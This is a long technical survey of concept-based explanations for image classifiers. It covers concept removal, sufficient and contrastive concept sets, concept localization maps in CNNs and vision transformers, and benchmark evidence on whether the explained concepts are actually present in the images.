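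A masked image may also look unlike anything in the training data. The classifier was probably never trained on a hummingbird with a black rectangle on its throat, so its probability could fall because of the rectangle rather than the missing red. It could even treat the rectangle as evidence for a bird with a black throat. Tokas and colleagues acknowledge that a flat patch can itself attract the model's attention, and they offer seven fills partly for this reason. Each fill has its own drawback. Blurring, for instance, leaves the region's average color mostly intact, so a blurred red throat is still reddish. SigLIP chooses the fill by how well it hides the concept, without checking whether the result looks natural. Two images can also get different fills, which makes their scores harder to compare.

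One remedy is to replace the concept with something plausible. *OCCAM* (Russo, Giordano and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to list what is in the picture and another model to outline each item. An inpainting model, LaMa, then removes the item and fills the gap to match its surroundings. The score is again the drop in the classifier's confidence. A hummingbird's red throat might become plain feathers, which is closer to what the classifier saw in training. However, the inpainting model determines the replacement, so the score measures the effect of the red throat only relative to that substitute.

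Inpainting doesn't solve the problem of concepts that contain each other. According to OCCAM's summary in an example about macaws, the classifier relies most on "parrot", "tropical bird" and "plumage" and much less on "beak" and "eye". But removing the parrot also removes its beak, its eyes and everything else that identifies the bird. The drop may be larger simply because the removed area is larger. Russo and colleagues record each mask's area, so a user could compare concepts of similar size.

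Removing concepts from the activations avoids visible patches and inpainting, but it can still produce activations that no real image would. The vector (0, 2.5) in the earlier example might be one of these. If so, the classifier's response to it would be weak evidence of how it treats real images.

### Sets of concepts instead of a ranking

A list of scores can't show that either of two concepts would have been enough for the prediction. Canizales and colleagues (May 2026) report sets of concepts instead. An abductive explanation is a set of concepts that, if kept, preserves the prediction whichever others are erased. A contrastive explanation is a set whose erasure changes the prediction. Both kinds of set are minimal, meaning that no concept can be dropped without the set losing its defining property.

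These sets can differ between the two rules that Shapley values and Sobol indices could not distinguish. Suppose the prediction "hummingbird" needs the extra 3 points from "red throat" and "green back". If either concept is enough, {red throat} and {green back} are both sufficient, and only erasing both concepts changes the prediction. If both are needed, the pair is the only sufficient set, and erasing either concept changes the prediction.

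Canizales and colleagues find the sets using concept directions from CLIP's text network. They translate the classifier's activations into CLIP's space with a linear map, erase concepts there and translate the result back. For correctly classified images of ships, one sufficient set contains only "harbour". One contrastive set contains "bay" with a positive sign and "countryside" with a negative sign. The negative sign means that the activations point away from "countryside", so erasing that concept raises its score to zero. The prediction changes only if the classifier loses both the evidence for a bay and the evidence against countryside. Contrastive sets are therefore another way to detect that a concept's absence mattered.

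Checking whether a set is sufficient would in principle mean testing it with every combination of the remaining concepts. With a vocabulary of 300, that is about 2²⁹⁹ combinations for a set of one. The researchers avoid this by assuming that the classifier is monotonic, meaning that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original one, whether or not the original was correct. They then need only one test, with every concept outside the set erased.

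The assumption often fails. The researchers took widely shared sufficient sets and restored up to ten randomly chosen concepts one at a time. The prediction stayed the same in 53% to 99% of the checks, depending on the classifier and the group of images. A set called sufficient may therefore be enough only when most other concepts are absent. Contrastive sets are more reliable in this respect, because the researchers prove that their definition of a smallest contrastive set gives the same result with or without the assumption.

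Monotonicity also implies that every sufficient set for an image shares at least one concept with every contrastive set for that image. For example, if "harbour" alone is sufficient for an image, erasing "bay" and "countryside" while keeping "harbour" can't change the prediction. The two ship explanations must therefore apply to different images, unless monotonicity fails. One of the search algorithms uses this rule to find both kinds of set at once.

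Even a correct sufficient set doesn't contain everything the classifier used. Ortho erases only the parts of the activations that the vocabulary's directions cover. If the vector has 512 numbers and the vocabulary has 300 concepts, at least 212 dimensions remain untouched. "Harbour" may be sufficient only together with unnamed information in those dimensions. That information isn't enough alone, because the search tests the empty set first and would stop there if erasing every concept left the prediction unchanged.

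The number of sets per image can be impractically large. For correctly classified cars, one search with Ortho found an average of 548 sufficient and 1,602 contrastive sets per image. Canizales and colleagues therefore look for sets that recur across images with the same predicted and true class. Ten or fewer sets were enough to cover all the images in most of the groups they studied. With CLIP as the classifier, the set "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea" was one of the five most widely shared explanations for ship images. Either the classifier uses something sausage-like as evidence of a ship, or the direction that CLIP associates with the word "sausage" represents something else, such as an elongated shape.

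## How is a concept located within the image?

A concept map locates a concept by giving it one number for each position in the image. It can show whether "red" refers to the hummingbird's throat or to the petals next to it, which a list of contributions can't. The positions usually form a coarse grid, which the explainer enlarges and lays over the photograph.

### Maps of where a concept was detected

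The simplest concept map needs no extra calculation, because an SAE that scores each patch separately already produces a grid of scores for each concept. Wittenmayer and colleagues display this grid as a heatmap.

Other explainers compute one score for the whole image and have to work back to positions. This is easiest in a convolutional neural network (CNN), an older kind of classifier in which each layer combines only neighboring positions. A CNN layer produces a stack of feature maps, one grid of activations per channel. Before the final classification, many CNNs average each feature map into a single number, and a concept vector v_k then turns these averages into a concept score. Concept activation mapping, which Aysel and colleagues introduced, applies the same vector before the averaging:

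F_k(p) = (1/d) Σ_h v_kh A_h(p)

Here A_h(p) is the activation of channel h at position p, and d is the number of channels. If there are two channels, with activations of 3 and 1 at some position, and the concept vector is (2, −1), the map's value there is (6 − 1)/2 = 2.5. The average of the map over all positions equals the image's concept score, apart from the factor 1/d, so the map splits the score exactly among the positions.

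However, each position covers a large area. ResNet-50, a common CNN, reduces a 224 × 224 pixel image to a 7 × 7 grid, so each value represents a 32 × 32 pixel square. Enlarging the map smooths its outlines but adds no detail. If the software also scales each map to its own maximum, even a very weak map gets a bright spot, and "long bill" will seem to have a location in a photograph that shows no bill.

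Some concept scores are not a weighted sum of averaged channels. In that case, an explainer can apply a saliency method to the concept score instead of the class score. Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025), in *CE-FAM*, do this with Grad-CAM, a saliency method that weights each feature map by the average gradient of the class score. They train a small network on the classifier's activations to imitate CLIP's image vector, and they compare its output with the vector of a phrase t to get a concept score S_t. The map is then

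R_t(p) = ReLU(Σ_h β_h A_h(p))

where β_h is the average gradient of S_t with respect to channel h. If S_t were a weighted sum of averaged channels, β_h would be proportional to v_kh, and the result would be a concept activation map with its negative values removed.

Kuroki and Yamasaki calculate such a map at every layer. To choose one, they take each layer's most important channels for the concept, replace them one by one with the layer's average activation, and keep the map from the layer where this lowers S_t most. To measure the concept's contribution, they make the same replacements but record the class probability instead of S_t. The explanation has a map of where the concept was detected and a single number for its effect on the class.

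Locating a concept is harder with CRAFT because it finds its non-negative scores u by a search rather than a fixed formula. Gradient-based saliency methods require the gradient of u with respect to the pixels, which depends on how u changes with the activations a. Fel and colleagues explain that the obvious shortcut, inverting the factorization with a pseudo-inverse, doesn't work because it ignores the requirement that scores be non-negative.

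In the earlier example, the directions were (2, 1, 0) for "red throat" and (0, 1, 1) for "petal". For activations of (4, 1, 0), the pseudo-inverse gives scores of 1.89 and −0.44, while the non-negative search gives 1.8 and 0. A slight change in the activations would leave the non-negative search's "petal" score at 0, so its gradient is zero and a gradient-based map for "petal" should be blank, whereas the pseudo-inverse would still produce a map.

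Fel and colleagues use implicit differentiation instead. The best scores satisfy a set of equations G(u, a) = 0, which encode both the quality of the fit and the ban on negative scores. These equations must still hold after a small change in a, which determines how u has to change:

∂u/∂a = −(∂G/∂u)⁻¹ ∂G/∂a

In this formula, u also includes auxiliary variables that enforce the ban. The calculation doesn't have to go back through the steps of the search. Ordinary backpropagation then carries the result from the activations to the pixels, so any gradient-based saliency method can be used. Fel and colleagues use Grad-CAM for their chain-saw maps. Methods that hide parts of the image don't need a gradient, since they can repeat the search for each altered image.

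### Maps of where a concept affected the class

All of these maps show where an explainer detected a concept, but the classifier may have used the concept elsewhere or in only some of those places. Suppose the hummingbird hovers at a red flower and a 3 × 3 grid covers the photograph. The flower fills two cells on the left, and the bird's throat is in the center.

| Row | Detected: left | Detected: center | Detected: right | Effect: left | Effect: center | Effect: right |
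|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Bottom | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The flower accounts for 9 of the 11 points in the detection map for "red" but has no effect on the logit. This could happen if a later unit subtracts the "petal" score from the "red" score and sets negative results to zero. The "petal" score is 6 in both flower cells, so the unit outputs 0 there. At the throat, the "petal" score is 0, so the unit outputs 2, and multiplying by a class weight of 1.6 gives 3.2.

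The detection map and the effect map can differ in this way only if a concept's effect on the network's output depends on where it appears. A CBM that averages a concept's score over the image and then multiplies it by a class weight gives every position the same weight, so the effect map is the detection map times a constant, and the red flower would count as evidence for a hummingbird.

### Tracing relevance through a concept

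Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, produce both kinds of map with one procedure. It extends layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a saliency method that starts from a class's logit and passes it backward through the network. Each unit j divides its relevance R_j among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to its activation:

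R_{i←j} = (z_ij / z_j) R_j

Here z_ij is input i's activation times its weight, and z_j is the sum over all inputs. If the "red" unit at the throat has a relevance of 3.2, and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, the inputs receive 2.4 and 0.8. Each input's relevance is the sum of what it receives from all units, and the process continues down to the pixels.

Concept relevance propagation (CRP) adds a filter that sets the relevance of every channel at a chosen layer to zero, except the channel that represents the concept. The relevance that reaches the pixels has then passed through that channel, so the map shows where the concept affected the class logit. If the backward pass starts from the channel's own activation instead of the logit, the map shows where the concept was detected. In the example, the map that starts from the logit would be blank on the flower because the later unit is inactive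 there and passes no relevance back.

Achtibat and colleagues argue that high activation need not mean high relevance, using a similar example in which two strongly active inputs feed an inactive unit. For one channel in the middle of a ResNet, they report a correlation of only 0.11 between activation and relevance. A single channel doesn't establish how common the mismatch is, but it shows that a detection map can be a poor substitute for an effect map.

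LRP is designed to preserve the total relevance from layer to layer, so the sum of a concept's CRP map measures the concept's contribution, and the sum over a region measures how much of that contribution comes from the region. Adding up the maps of all the channels in a layer gives the ordinary LRP saliency map. For a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the saliency map mainly highlights the head. In the CRP maps, "red spot" and "black eyes" appear on the head, two concepts of dots appear on the torso, and "elongated dots and stripes" appears on the wings.

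Achtibat and colleagues also combine the maps into a concept atlas, which divides the image into small regions and colors each by its most relevant concept. In the flicker's tail, "red spot" ranks second because of a red stripe that a viewer could easily miss.

CRP's maps assume that each channel represents one concept, although a channel may respond to several unrelated things. The maps also depend on LRP's rule for dividing relevance, which its designers chose and which does not measure what would happen if a pixel changed.

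### Exact pixel sums in B-cos networks

FaCT's B-cos layers don't need a separate rule for dividing credit. For a given image, the layers up to the concept amount to a single set of effective weights, just as the later layers do when FaCT splits a logit into concepts. The concept's total activation is therefore an exact sum over pixels x and color channels c:

Σ_p u_k(p) = Σ_x Σ_c w̃_k(x, c) I(x, c)

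Here u_k(p) is the concept's score at position p and I(x, c) is the pixel's value. Each term of the sum on the right is one pixel's share of the detection, at the image's full resolution. To make an effect map, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues multiply the score at each position by its effective weight for the class, then trace the product back to the pixels. The values in this map add up to the concept's contribution to the logit.

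FaCT reports no distinguishable difference between the two kinds of map in its experiments, but gives no measurements of their similarity. All its figures show detection maps. The two kinds would be expected to look alike if most concepts occur in only one part of an image, because the class score then can't depend more on one occurrence than on another. Images like the one with the red flower would be a better test. In FaCT's school bus example, the percentage for "yellow" measures an effect on the logit, but the heatmap beside it shows only where yellow was detected.

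### ConEx step by step

ConEx (Elisha et al., ICML 2026) explains CNNs that were not designed to be interpretable. Its five steps combine a detection map, LRP and masking.

ConEx uses GPT-4o to list visual attributes for each class, such as "floppy ears" for a golden retriever. GroundedSAM then searches the class's images for each attribute and outlines any matches. ConEx keeps a concept if it appears in at least 15% of the class's images and its outlines overlap the outline of the whole object by at least 20%. This left 3,602 concepts for ImageNet. The overlap requirement favors parts of the object, so it would probably exclude a background concept such as "water", and ConEx could then not reveal that a classifier relied on water.

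**Building the concept vector.** ConEx takes 100 segments that show the concept and 100 that show other concepts, and computes the activations of each at the last convolutional layer. The concept vector is the difference between the two averages:

v_k = μ_k⁺ − μ_k⁻

ConEx passes a segment's outline through the network along with the image and discards activations from outside the outline at every layer. At the first layer only, it fills a narrow border around the segment with the average of nearby visible pixels. Putting the segment on a black background instead would create an artificial edge, which the network might detect as a feature.

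Elisha and colleagues compared vectors built from segments with vectors built from whole images. On held-out segments, the average cosine similarity between the vector and the activations was 0.68 for segment vectors and 0.59 for whole-image vectors. This supports using segments, though testing on segments also favors vectors built from them.

**Drawing the presence map.** ConEx averages the concept vector over positions, which leaves one weight per channel, and uses these weights to add up the feature maps:

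M_k(p) = min(1, ReLU(Σ_h v_kh A_h(p)) / n_k)

This is close to concept activation mapping, except for the scaling. The constant n_k is the highest value the same calculation gives for the average positive example, so a value of 1 means the concept is at least as strong as in its typical examples. Since n_k doesn't depend on the image being explained, a weak map stays dim.

**Multiplying by relevance.** The presence map doesn't depend on the class. To get an effect map for class c, ConEx multiplies it by LRP relevance scores S_h^c:

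E_k(p) = M_k(p) × Σ_h ReLU(v_kh) S_h^c(p)

The sum includes only channels with a positive weight for the concept. In the red flower example, the presence map is bright on the flower and the throat, but the relevance is zero on the flower, so the product keeps only the throat. The product can still credit one concept with relevance that belongs to another. If "red" and "shiny feathers" share a channel and the class relies on the sheen, the throat's relevance in that channel also counts toward "red". CRP has a similar problem when one channel represents several concepts.

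**Weighting by masking.** ConEx sets the region where M_k is above its own average to zero and records the relative drop in the class probability:

w_k = (p_c(x) − p_c(x without k)) / p_c(x)

If masking "red throat" lowers the probability from 87% to 22%, the weight is 0.75. The final map is the sum of the effect maps, each multiplied by its weight.

Because ConEx masks one concept at a time, it can count overlapping concepts twice. "Red throat" and "throat feathers" would have nearly the same mask, and both could get a weight of 0.75 for the same drop. Elisha and colleagues limit the values where concepts overlap, which keeps the map within range but doesn't divide the credit between the concepts. Masking one concept at a time can also undercount concepts. If either of two separate parts is enough for the prediction, both almost vanish from the final map, even if LRP found both relevant.

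ConEx applies the concept vector to the last convolutional layer, which in a standard ResNet-50 has the 7 × 7 grid described earlier, although Elisha and colleagues describe the resulting maps as pixel-accurate. The outlines from GroundedSAM are much finer, but ConEx uses them to build the concept vectors, not to draw the map for a new image.

### Why location is harder in vision transformers

ConEx draws local maps only for CNNs. For vision transformers, it gives only global explanations, and Elisha and colleagues describe locating concepts in these models as an open problem. In a transformer, attention lets any patch receive information from any other in a single layer. A deep CNN also mixes information from distant parts of an image, but gradually, through neighboring positions.

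Suppose "red throat" scores 10 on a throat patch and 0 on a flower patch. If attention adds 30% of the throat patch's content to the flower patch's vector, the flower patch scores 3 for "red throat" after one layer, although it shows only petals. A map read directly from the patch vectors would then highlight part of the flower. The SAE's score is correct, because the vector does contain that information, but it is wrong to assume that the vector describes only its own square of the image.

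The choice of layer in ConEx fits this account. For transformers, Elisha and colleagues build a concept vector by averaging the patch embeddings inside a segment. In the 12-layer ViT-B, the cosine similarity between concept vectors and held-out segments was 0.49 at the first layer, 0.54 at the sixth and 0.40 at the last. The decline after the middle layers could mean that the embeddings describe their own patches less and less. But cosine similarity can also change between layers for other reasons, so this is only indirect evidence.

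Some patch embeddings seem to have little to do with their position. Kazmierczak and colleagues call them pseudo-registers. They are vectors of unusual length in which the transformer appears to store information about the whole image, and they can appear as isolated bright spots in a concept map. Patch size is another difficulty, because a 16 × 16 pixel patch can contain both an eye and part of a beak.

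Kuroki and Yamasaki apply their method to transformers by arranging the patch vectors in a grid and treating them as feature maps. This makes the formula usable but doesn't undo the mixing.

Wittenmayer and colleagues try to reduce errors in the patch vectors before the SAE scores them. They use DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, to estimate which patches belong together, and average each CLIP patch vector with those of similar patches. If the vector for one flower patch contains information about the bird's throat and the vectors for the other flower patches don't, averaging dilutes the misplaced information. But averaging can also blur a real boundary. If DINO groups the throat with the rest of the bird's plumage, "red throat" may spread over the breast.

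Kazmierczak and colleagues avoid reading the final patch vectors. Their method, CHILI, splits CLIP's score for a phrase according to how each patch fed into the class token:

S = Σ_l Σ_h Σ_i A_ilh + ε

A_ilh is the amount that patch i added to the score through attention head h in layer l. The remainder ε includes the contributions of the layers' other components, which have no position in this calculation. For each head, the values A_ilh form a small map. To remove the pseudo-registers, CHILI applies a median filter, which replaces each value with the median of the 3 × 3 square around it. It then weights each head by how well its maps overlap with hand-labeled outlines of concepts in a set of training images. The weighted maps add up to an "object" map, and the rest of the filtered values form a "context" map.

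The median filter can also erase small concepts. A bright block of 2 × 2 patches on a dark background never fills more than four of the nine places in a 3 × 3 square, so the median is always dark and the block disappears. A line one patch wide, roughly the shape of a hummingbird's bill, disappears too. CHILI's split into layers also doesn't remove all the mixing between patches. If the flower patch took in information about the throat in layer 3 and passed it to the class token in layer 10, CHILI attributes that contribution to the flower. Kazmierczak and colleagues acknowledge that they neglect such indirect effects and couldn't fully separate object from context.

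Tracing a concept's score back to the pixels deals with the mixing more directly. FaCT also works with B-cos vision transformers, where the effective weights include the attention weights. It would then trace the flower patch's score of 3 through attention to the throat's pixels. But the trace treats the attention weights as fixed, even though they also depend on the image. If the throat's main role was to make the class token attend to the wing, the trace would credit the wing.

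Hiding parts of the image and recomputing the concept score would also capture that role, because the attention weights would change with the image. CRAFT can already use saliency methods like this, but they require running the network many times and have the drawbacks of masking described earlier.

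## Are the concepts named in an explanation present in the image?

An explainer can give "long bill" a score, a contribution and a map even if the photograph shows no bill. Researchers measure how often this happens by comparing explanations with labels and outlines that people made for the same images.

### The top concept in bird photographs

In January 2025, Aysel and colleagues ran such a test on post-hoc CBMs, which add a concept layer to a trained classifier. Using a ResNet-18, a CNN already trained on the CUB birds, they learned a CAV for each of the 112 standard concepts from 100 images with the concept and 100 without it. A photograph's score for a concept is its projection on that concept's CAV. A new final layer predicts the species from the 112 scores, so each concept's contribution to a class is its score times its weight for that class.

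For every test photograph, they ranked the concepts in three ways and checked whether the dataset's labels list the top ones as present.

| Concepts ranked by | Top concept present | Top 3 present | Top 5 present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 84.3% | 80.1% | 77.2% |
| Class weight | 39.2% | 37.9% | 37.1% |
| Contribution | 49.3% | 44.3% | 41.2% |

The concept that contributed most to the prediction was present in only about half of the photographs, and in 55.4% of those where the model predicted the right species. For one American redstart, a bird with a black throat, the top concept was "white throat".

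The raw-score ranking does much better because it favors concepts that match the photograph, whether or not they matter to the species. "Black eyes" is an extreme case. Aysel and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare each concept's average score per species with the human labels, and "black eyes" had the best match of all 112 concepts, at 0.82. When they compared the class weights with the labels instead, it had the worst match, at −0.63. This is likely because so many birds have black eyes that the concept barely helps to tell species apart, so training does little to raise its weight for the species that have it. Concepts like this can raise the raw-score ranking's result toward 84.3% without explaining any prediction.

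The rankings also differ because projections can be negative. Suppose "white throat" scores −2 on the redstart and has a weight of −1.5 for that species, so it contributes +3. The classifier would be treating the lack of a white throat as evidence for the redstart, which is sensible for a black-throated bird, but the test would count the concept as a false detection. The 49.3% doesn't separate such cases from real errors. Aysel and colleagues also say they rank concepts by the magnitude of their contribution. If they mean the absolute value, some of the top concepts may have counted against the predicted species.

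### Base rates and faulty labels

Whether 49.3% is high or low depends on how many concepts a typical bird has. The 112 concepts form 28 groups of alternatives, such as six wing colors. If every bird had exactly one concept from each group, 25% of the labels would be positive. The true share could be lower because some groups lack common options (the vocabulary has no red throat, for example). It could also be higher because a wing can have two colors. On this rough estimate, the top contributing concept is present about twice as often as a randomly chosen one. Random choice is too weak a baseline for the raw scores, since a program that named "black eyes" for every bird would probably also do well.

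The labels can also be wrong. The standard CUB labels apply to whole species and often disagree with the original annotations. Saralajew and colleagues found that in about 65% of these disagreements, the annotator saw the concept but the species label marks it as absent. This can happen when the males and females of a species look different and the majority vote removes the rarer plumage. A test that relies on species labels will therefore count some visible concepts as missing. The original annotations also mark some concepts as present when they are not visible, such as body and tail concepts in one photograph that shows only a bird's head.

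These faults make the exact percentages unreliable, but they are unlikely to explain the gap between 49.3% and 84.3%, because both rankings were graded against the same labels.

### Is the map in the right place?

Aysel and colleagues also tested whether the concept maps of the top-ranked concepts highlight the right part of the bird. CUB gives the center of 12 body parts, such as the beak and the throat. They matched 89 concepts to these parts and left out the rest, such as overall size. Using regions of three sizes, they checked whether the part's center fell within the most active region of the map.

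| Size of the region | Random region | Top concept by contribution | Top concept by raw score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/12 of the image | 8.3% | 13.3% | 14.9% |
| 1/4 of the image | 25% | 33.4% | 39.2% |
| 1/2 of the image | 50% | 59.0% | 54.5% |

A success rate of 59.0% is only 9 points above the 50% that a random half of the image would achieve. Kuroki and Yamasaki include this kind of comparison in their measure, which rates a map relative to both a random region and the ideal one. By the same logic, 59.0% is 18% of the way from chance to perfection, and 13.3% is only 5% of the way.

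Even a random region may be too easy to beat, because photographers tend to place the bird near the middle, and a map that always highlighted the center would probably do better than chance. On the other hand, some failures may come from the test. Aysel and colleagues acknowledge that they had to guess which body part each concept belongs to, and that the maps they added to a model not designed to have any may be imperfect. For example, the map for "grey leg" on a nuthatch covers the whole bird, either because the score depends on the whole bird or because the map is too coarse to show that it depends on the leg.

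Choi and Lim got better results with SAEs, whose patch scores already form a map. They used 2,000 images from ADE20K, in which people had outlined 150 kinds of things. For each kind, they picked the SAE concept that best matched the outlines in the training images and measured its average precision on new images. Average precision is the share of highlighted pixels that belong to the object, averaged over a range of cutoffs for highlighting. A perfect map scores 1, and a random map scores roughly the share of pixels that the object covers.

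The SAE maps scored 0.399. Attention maps from two vision-language models scored 0.302 (LLaVA-NeXT) and 0.098 (BLIP-2). Four SAEs trained from different random starting points scored almost the same. The SAE maps were best for large regions such as lakes and worse for small objects, because they have only 16 × 16 cells.

The attention maps are a weak baseline because the researchers averaged them over all layers but used labels to pick the best of thousands of SAE concepts. Because of this selection, the 0.399 shows only that the dictionary contains a reasonably well-placed concept for many kinds of things. The concepts at the top of a particular explanation may be different ones.

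The same goes for Choi and Lim's test of presence, which covers six labeled datasets. They again used training images to choose the best concept and a cutoff for each label. The SAE's F1 score averaged 0.72, ranging from 0.83 for objects to 0.55 for emotions in faces. Captions from LLaVA-NeXT averaged 0.58, although they did slightly better than the SAE on human actions.

The result can depend heavily on how researchers pick the concept. Wittenmayer and colleagues use two measures based on intersection over union, the area where a map and a human outline overlap divided by the total area they cover. Locality uses the best-matching concept for each image, so with thousands of concepts to choose from, one may fit a wing by luck each time. Consistency requires a single concept to match the label across all images. An image that has only the concept or only the label scores zero, so only this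 measure penalizes a concept for appearing in images without the label.

### What CLIP detects when the concept is missing

In October 2025, Kazmierczak and colleagues tested whether CLIP's concept scores reflect what is in the picture. They chose pairs of classes and, for each pair, a concept that belongs only to the first class, such as a body part. They then compared CLIP's scores for the concept on images of the first class with the concept visible, images of the first class with the concept out of view, and images of the second class. They used three datasets, including MonumAI, a set of photographs of monuments in different architectural styles, and drew new random images ten times for each combination.

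| Dataset | Same class, concept visible | Same class, concept not visible | Other class | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |

The scores appear to be cosine similarities multiplied by 100. The failure rate is the share of comparisons in which the images without the concept got the higher score, so guessing would give 50%. CLIP did no better than guessing on the bird photographs.

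On ImageNet, hiding the concept lowered CLIP's average score for it by only 0.17, while switching to a class that doesn't have the concept lowered the score by a further 4.36. CLIP's score for "beak" therefore mostly measures whether the picture shows a kind of animal that has one. No cutoff can reliably separate visible from hidden concepts, because scores within each set vary by about 2 points from image to image, far more than the 0.17 difference between the two averages.

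The test covers concepts closely tied to one class, which are the ones CLIP is most likely to infer from context. CLIP may do better on a concept like "water", which appears with many classes, but explanations of bird species consist largely of body parts.

### Concepts in pure noise

In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) fed 1.3 million images of random noise to a CLIP vision transformer and trained an SAE for each layer using only the resulting activations. They then ran 50,000 ImageNet photographs through the model to see which ones activated each concept.

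Many of the concepts were meaningful. The researchers called a concept pure if the labels of its 16 highest-scoring photographs had an average cosine similarity above 0.75, and a large share of the concepts met this threshold. A smaller number passed a harder test, in which adding the concept's direction to the activations of 32 unrelated photographs had to change CLIP's top label to the concept's own label in all 32.

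This suggests that noise activates some of the same directions that CLIP uses for real objects. The steering test is stronger evidence than the purity test, because it shows that the direction can affect CLIP's output. CLIP's activations already group similar photographs together, so even a random direction might single out 16 similar pictures and pass the purity test. The share of random directions that pass would be a useful comparison.

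In a second experiment, Suresh and colleagues used ordinary SAEs trained on photographs. They cut each test image into squares and shuffled the squares. More concepts became active as the squares got smaller. Squares of 28 × 28 pixels activated an average of 38 extra concepts in the sixth layer. Some of these may be responses to the new edges between squares. Still, a long list of active concepts can indicate that the model can't interpret the image, and a score above zero is poor evidence that a concept is in the image.

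### Birds with one altered feature

A blue jay nearly always has a blue crown, so a model can predict "blue crown" just by recognizing the species. Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) broke this correlation in *SUB* by generating images of birds with one altered attribute, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown.

The image generator often ignored such requests and drew an ordinary blue jay. The researchers therefore generated two images in parallel, one of the blue jay and one of a bird that the generator could easily draw with a yellow crown. At each step, they averaged the generator's predictions for the two images wherever these were similar, and they averaged less as the images took shape. For each combination of species and attribute, they made 500 images and kept the 50 in which a vision-language model most confidently recognized the new attribute. People then checked samples and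 removed unreliable combinations. The final set contains 38,400 images of 33 species.

Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) ran six kinds of CBM on these images in *CBM-Bench*, a set of tests published in November. All six had learned their concepts from the ordinary CUB photographs. Three are "soft" and pass graded values to the class predictor, while the other three are "hard" and pass only a 0 or a 1 for each concept.

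| Model | Type | Reports the new attribute | Still reports the old attribute | Location score, Grad-CAM | Location score, Guided Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | Soft | 28% | 39% | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| Concept embedding model (CEM) | Soft | 33% | 48% | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Minimal CBM | Soft | 33% | 41% | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Autoregressive CBM | Hard | 34% | 50% | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Stochastic CBM, amortized | Hard | 34% | 48% | 0.37 | 0.68 |
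| Stochastic CBM, global | Hard | 31% | 49% | 0.34 | 0.66 |

Every model reported the removed attribute more often than its replacement. On ordinary CUB photographs, all the models except the minimal CBM had a concept accuracy of 95% or 96%. The minimal CBM's result for new attributes had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points across training runs.

Alshami and colleagues describe the results for new attributes as below random chance, which they take to be 50%. That is an odd baseline, since most concepts are absent from most birds. Comparing the two columns is more informative, because a model that did not use the image would report both attributes equally often if they were equally common. The old attribute was reported more often, which fits Bader and colleagues' explanation that CBMs recognize the species and output its usual concepts. In their example, a CBM gave the yellow-crowned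 blue jay the same list of concepts as an ordinary one.

The last two columns show how well the models locate concepts in real photographs. The location score is the share of a concept's positive attribution that falls inside the human outline of the relevant part:

location score = attribution inside the outline / attribution in the whole image

With Grad-CAM, at least 60% of the attribution falls outside the right part for all six models. The scores were only 0.11 to 0.17 on PartImageNet and 0.06 to 0.07 on Pascal-Part, two other datasets with smaller parts. But a map that highlighted every pixel equally would get a score equal to the fraction of the image the part covers, so even 0.06 could be better than chance for a very small part.

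The scores also depend heavily on the method that draws the map. With Guided Grad-CAM, which produces finer maps, the standard CBM's score on CUB rises from 0.28 to 0.65. The method also affects how models rank against each other. On CUB, the rankings of the six models by Grad-CAM and by a third method, Input × Gradient, were almost uncorrelated (−0.03). A low location score is therefore not enough to show that a model relies on the wrong part of the image.

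### Leakage

A concept score leaks if it carries information about the class that is unrelated to its concept. Suppose two species both have long bills, and a CBM scores "long bill" at 0.80 for one species and 0.95 for the other. The class predictor can learn to tell the species apart from this difference, while a person reading the explanation learns only that both birds have long bills.

Alshami and colleagues measure leakage by comparing a concept's score s_k with its true label c_k:

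leakage_k = max(0, [I(s_k; y) − I(c_k; y)] / H(y))

I is mutual information, H is entropy, and y is the class. The measure is zero if a concept's score contains no more information about the class than the concept's true label does. Soft CBMs leaked more than hard CBMs, which had almost no leakage on any dataset because they round scores such as 0.80 and 0.95 to 1, removing the difference between them.

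PartImageNet has 158 classes but only 40 concepts, all of them coarse parts. A classifier given the true concept labels identified the class only about 12% of the time. The hard CBMs reached 9% to 10% accuracy, but the soft ones reached 71% to 75%. Both kinds predicted the concepts almost perfectly, so most of the soft models' accuracy must come from something other than which parts are present. Some of it may come from legitimate detail, such as how prominent a part is, but the explanation doesn't show that either.

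On CUB, the leakage measure misses cases where a model infers a concept from the species rather than from the visible part, because the species alone determines each "true" label. If a model classifies a bird as a hummingbird and predicts "long bill" when the bill is hidden, the prediction contains no information beyond the label, so its leakage is zero. The hard CBMs can therefore have almost no leakage and still predict the old attribute on about half of the altered birds.

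In an October 2026 audit, Saralajew and colleagues looked for this second kind of class information. They first estimated how well the species can be predicted from the concepts alone. Classifiers given only the original annotations of each photograph identified the species at most 37.5% of the time, while published CBMs often exceed 70%. The 37.5% isn't a strict limit, since the annotations are noisy and record only whether a concept is present, but the gap is large enough to need an explanation.

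To find where the extra information comes from, the researchers limited how much of the image each concept score could use. They compared a ResNet-50 with BagNets, networks whose features each depend on only a small square of the image. They trained every network on the concepts alone and tested how well a linear classifier could predict the species from the concept scores.

| Network | What one feature can depend on | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from concept scores |
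|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

Replacing ResNet-50 with BagNet-33 lowered concept accuracy by 5 percentage points and species accuracy by 29. Much of the species information in the ResNet's scores therefore seems to come from outside the small area where a person would look for the concept. Part of the drop is to be expected, because a small square may not contain a whole wing pattern, and the networks also differ in other ways. Training BagNet-33 on the species as well as the concepts put more species information into the scores but made them less accurate for the concepts. Species accuracy rose from 43% to 55%, while concept accuracy fell from 90% to 71%.

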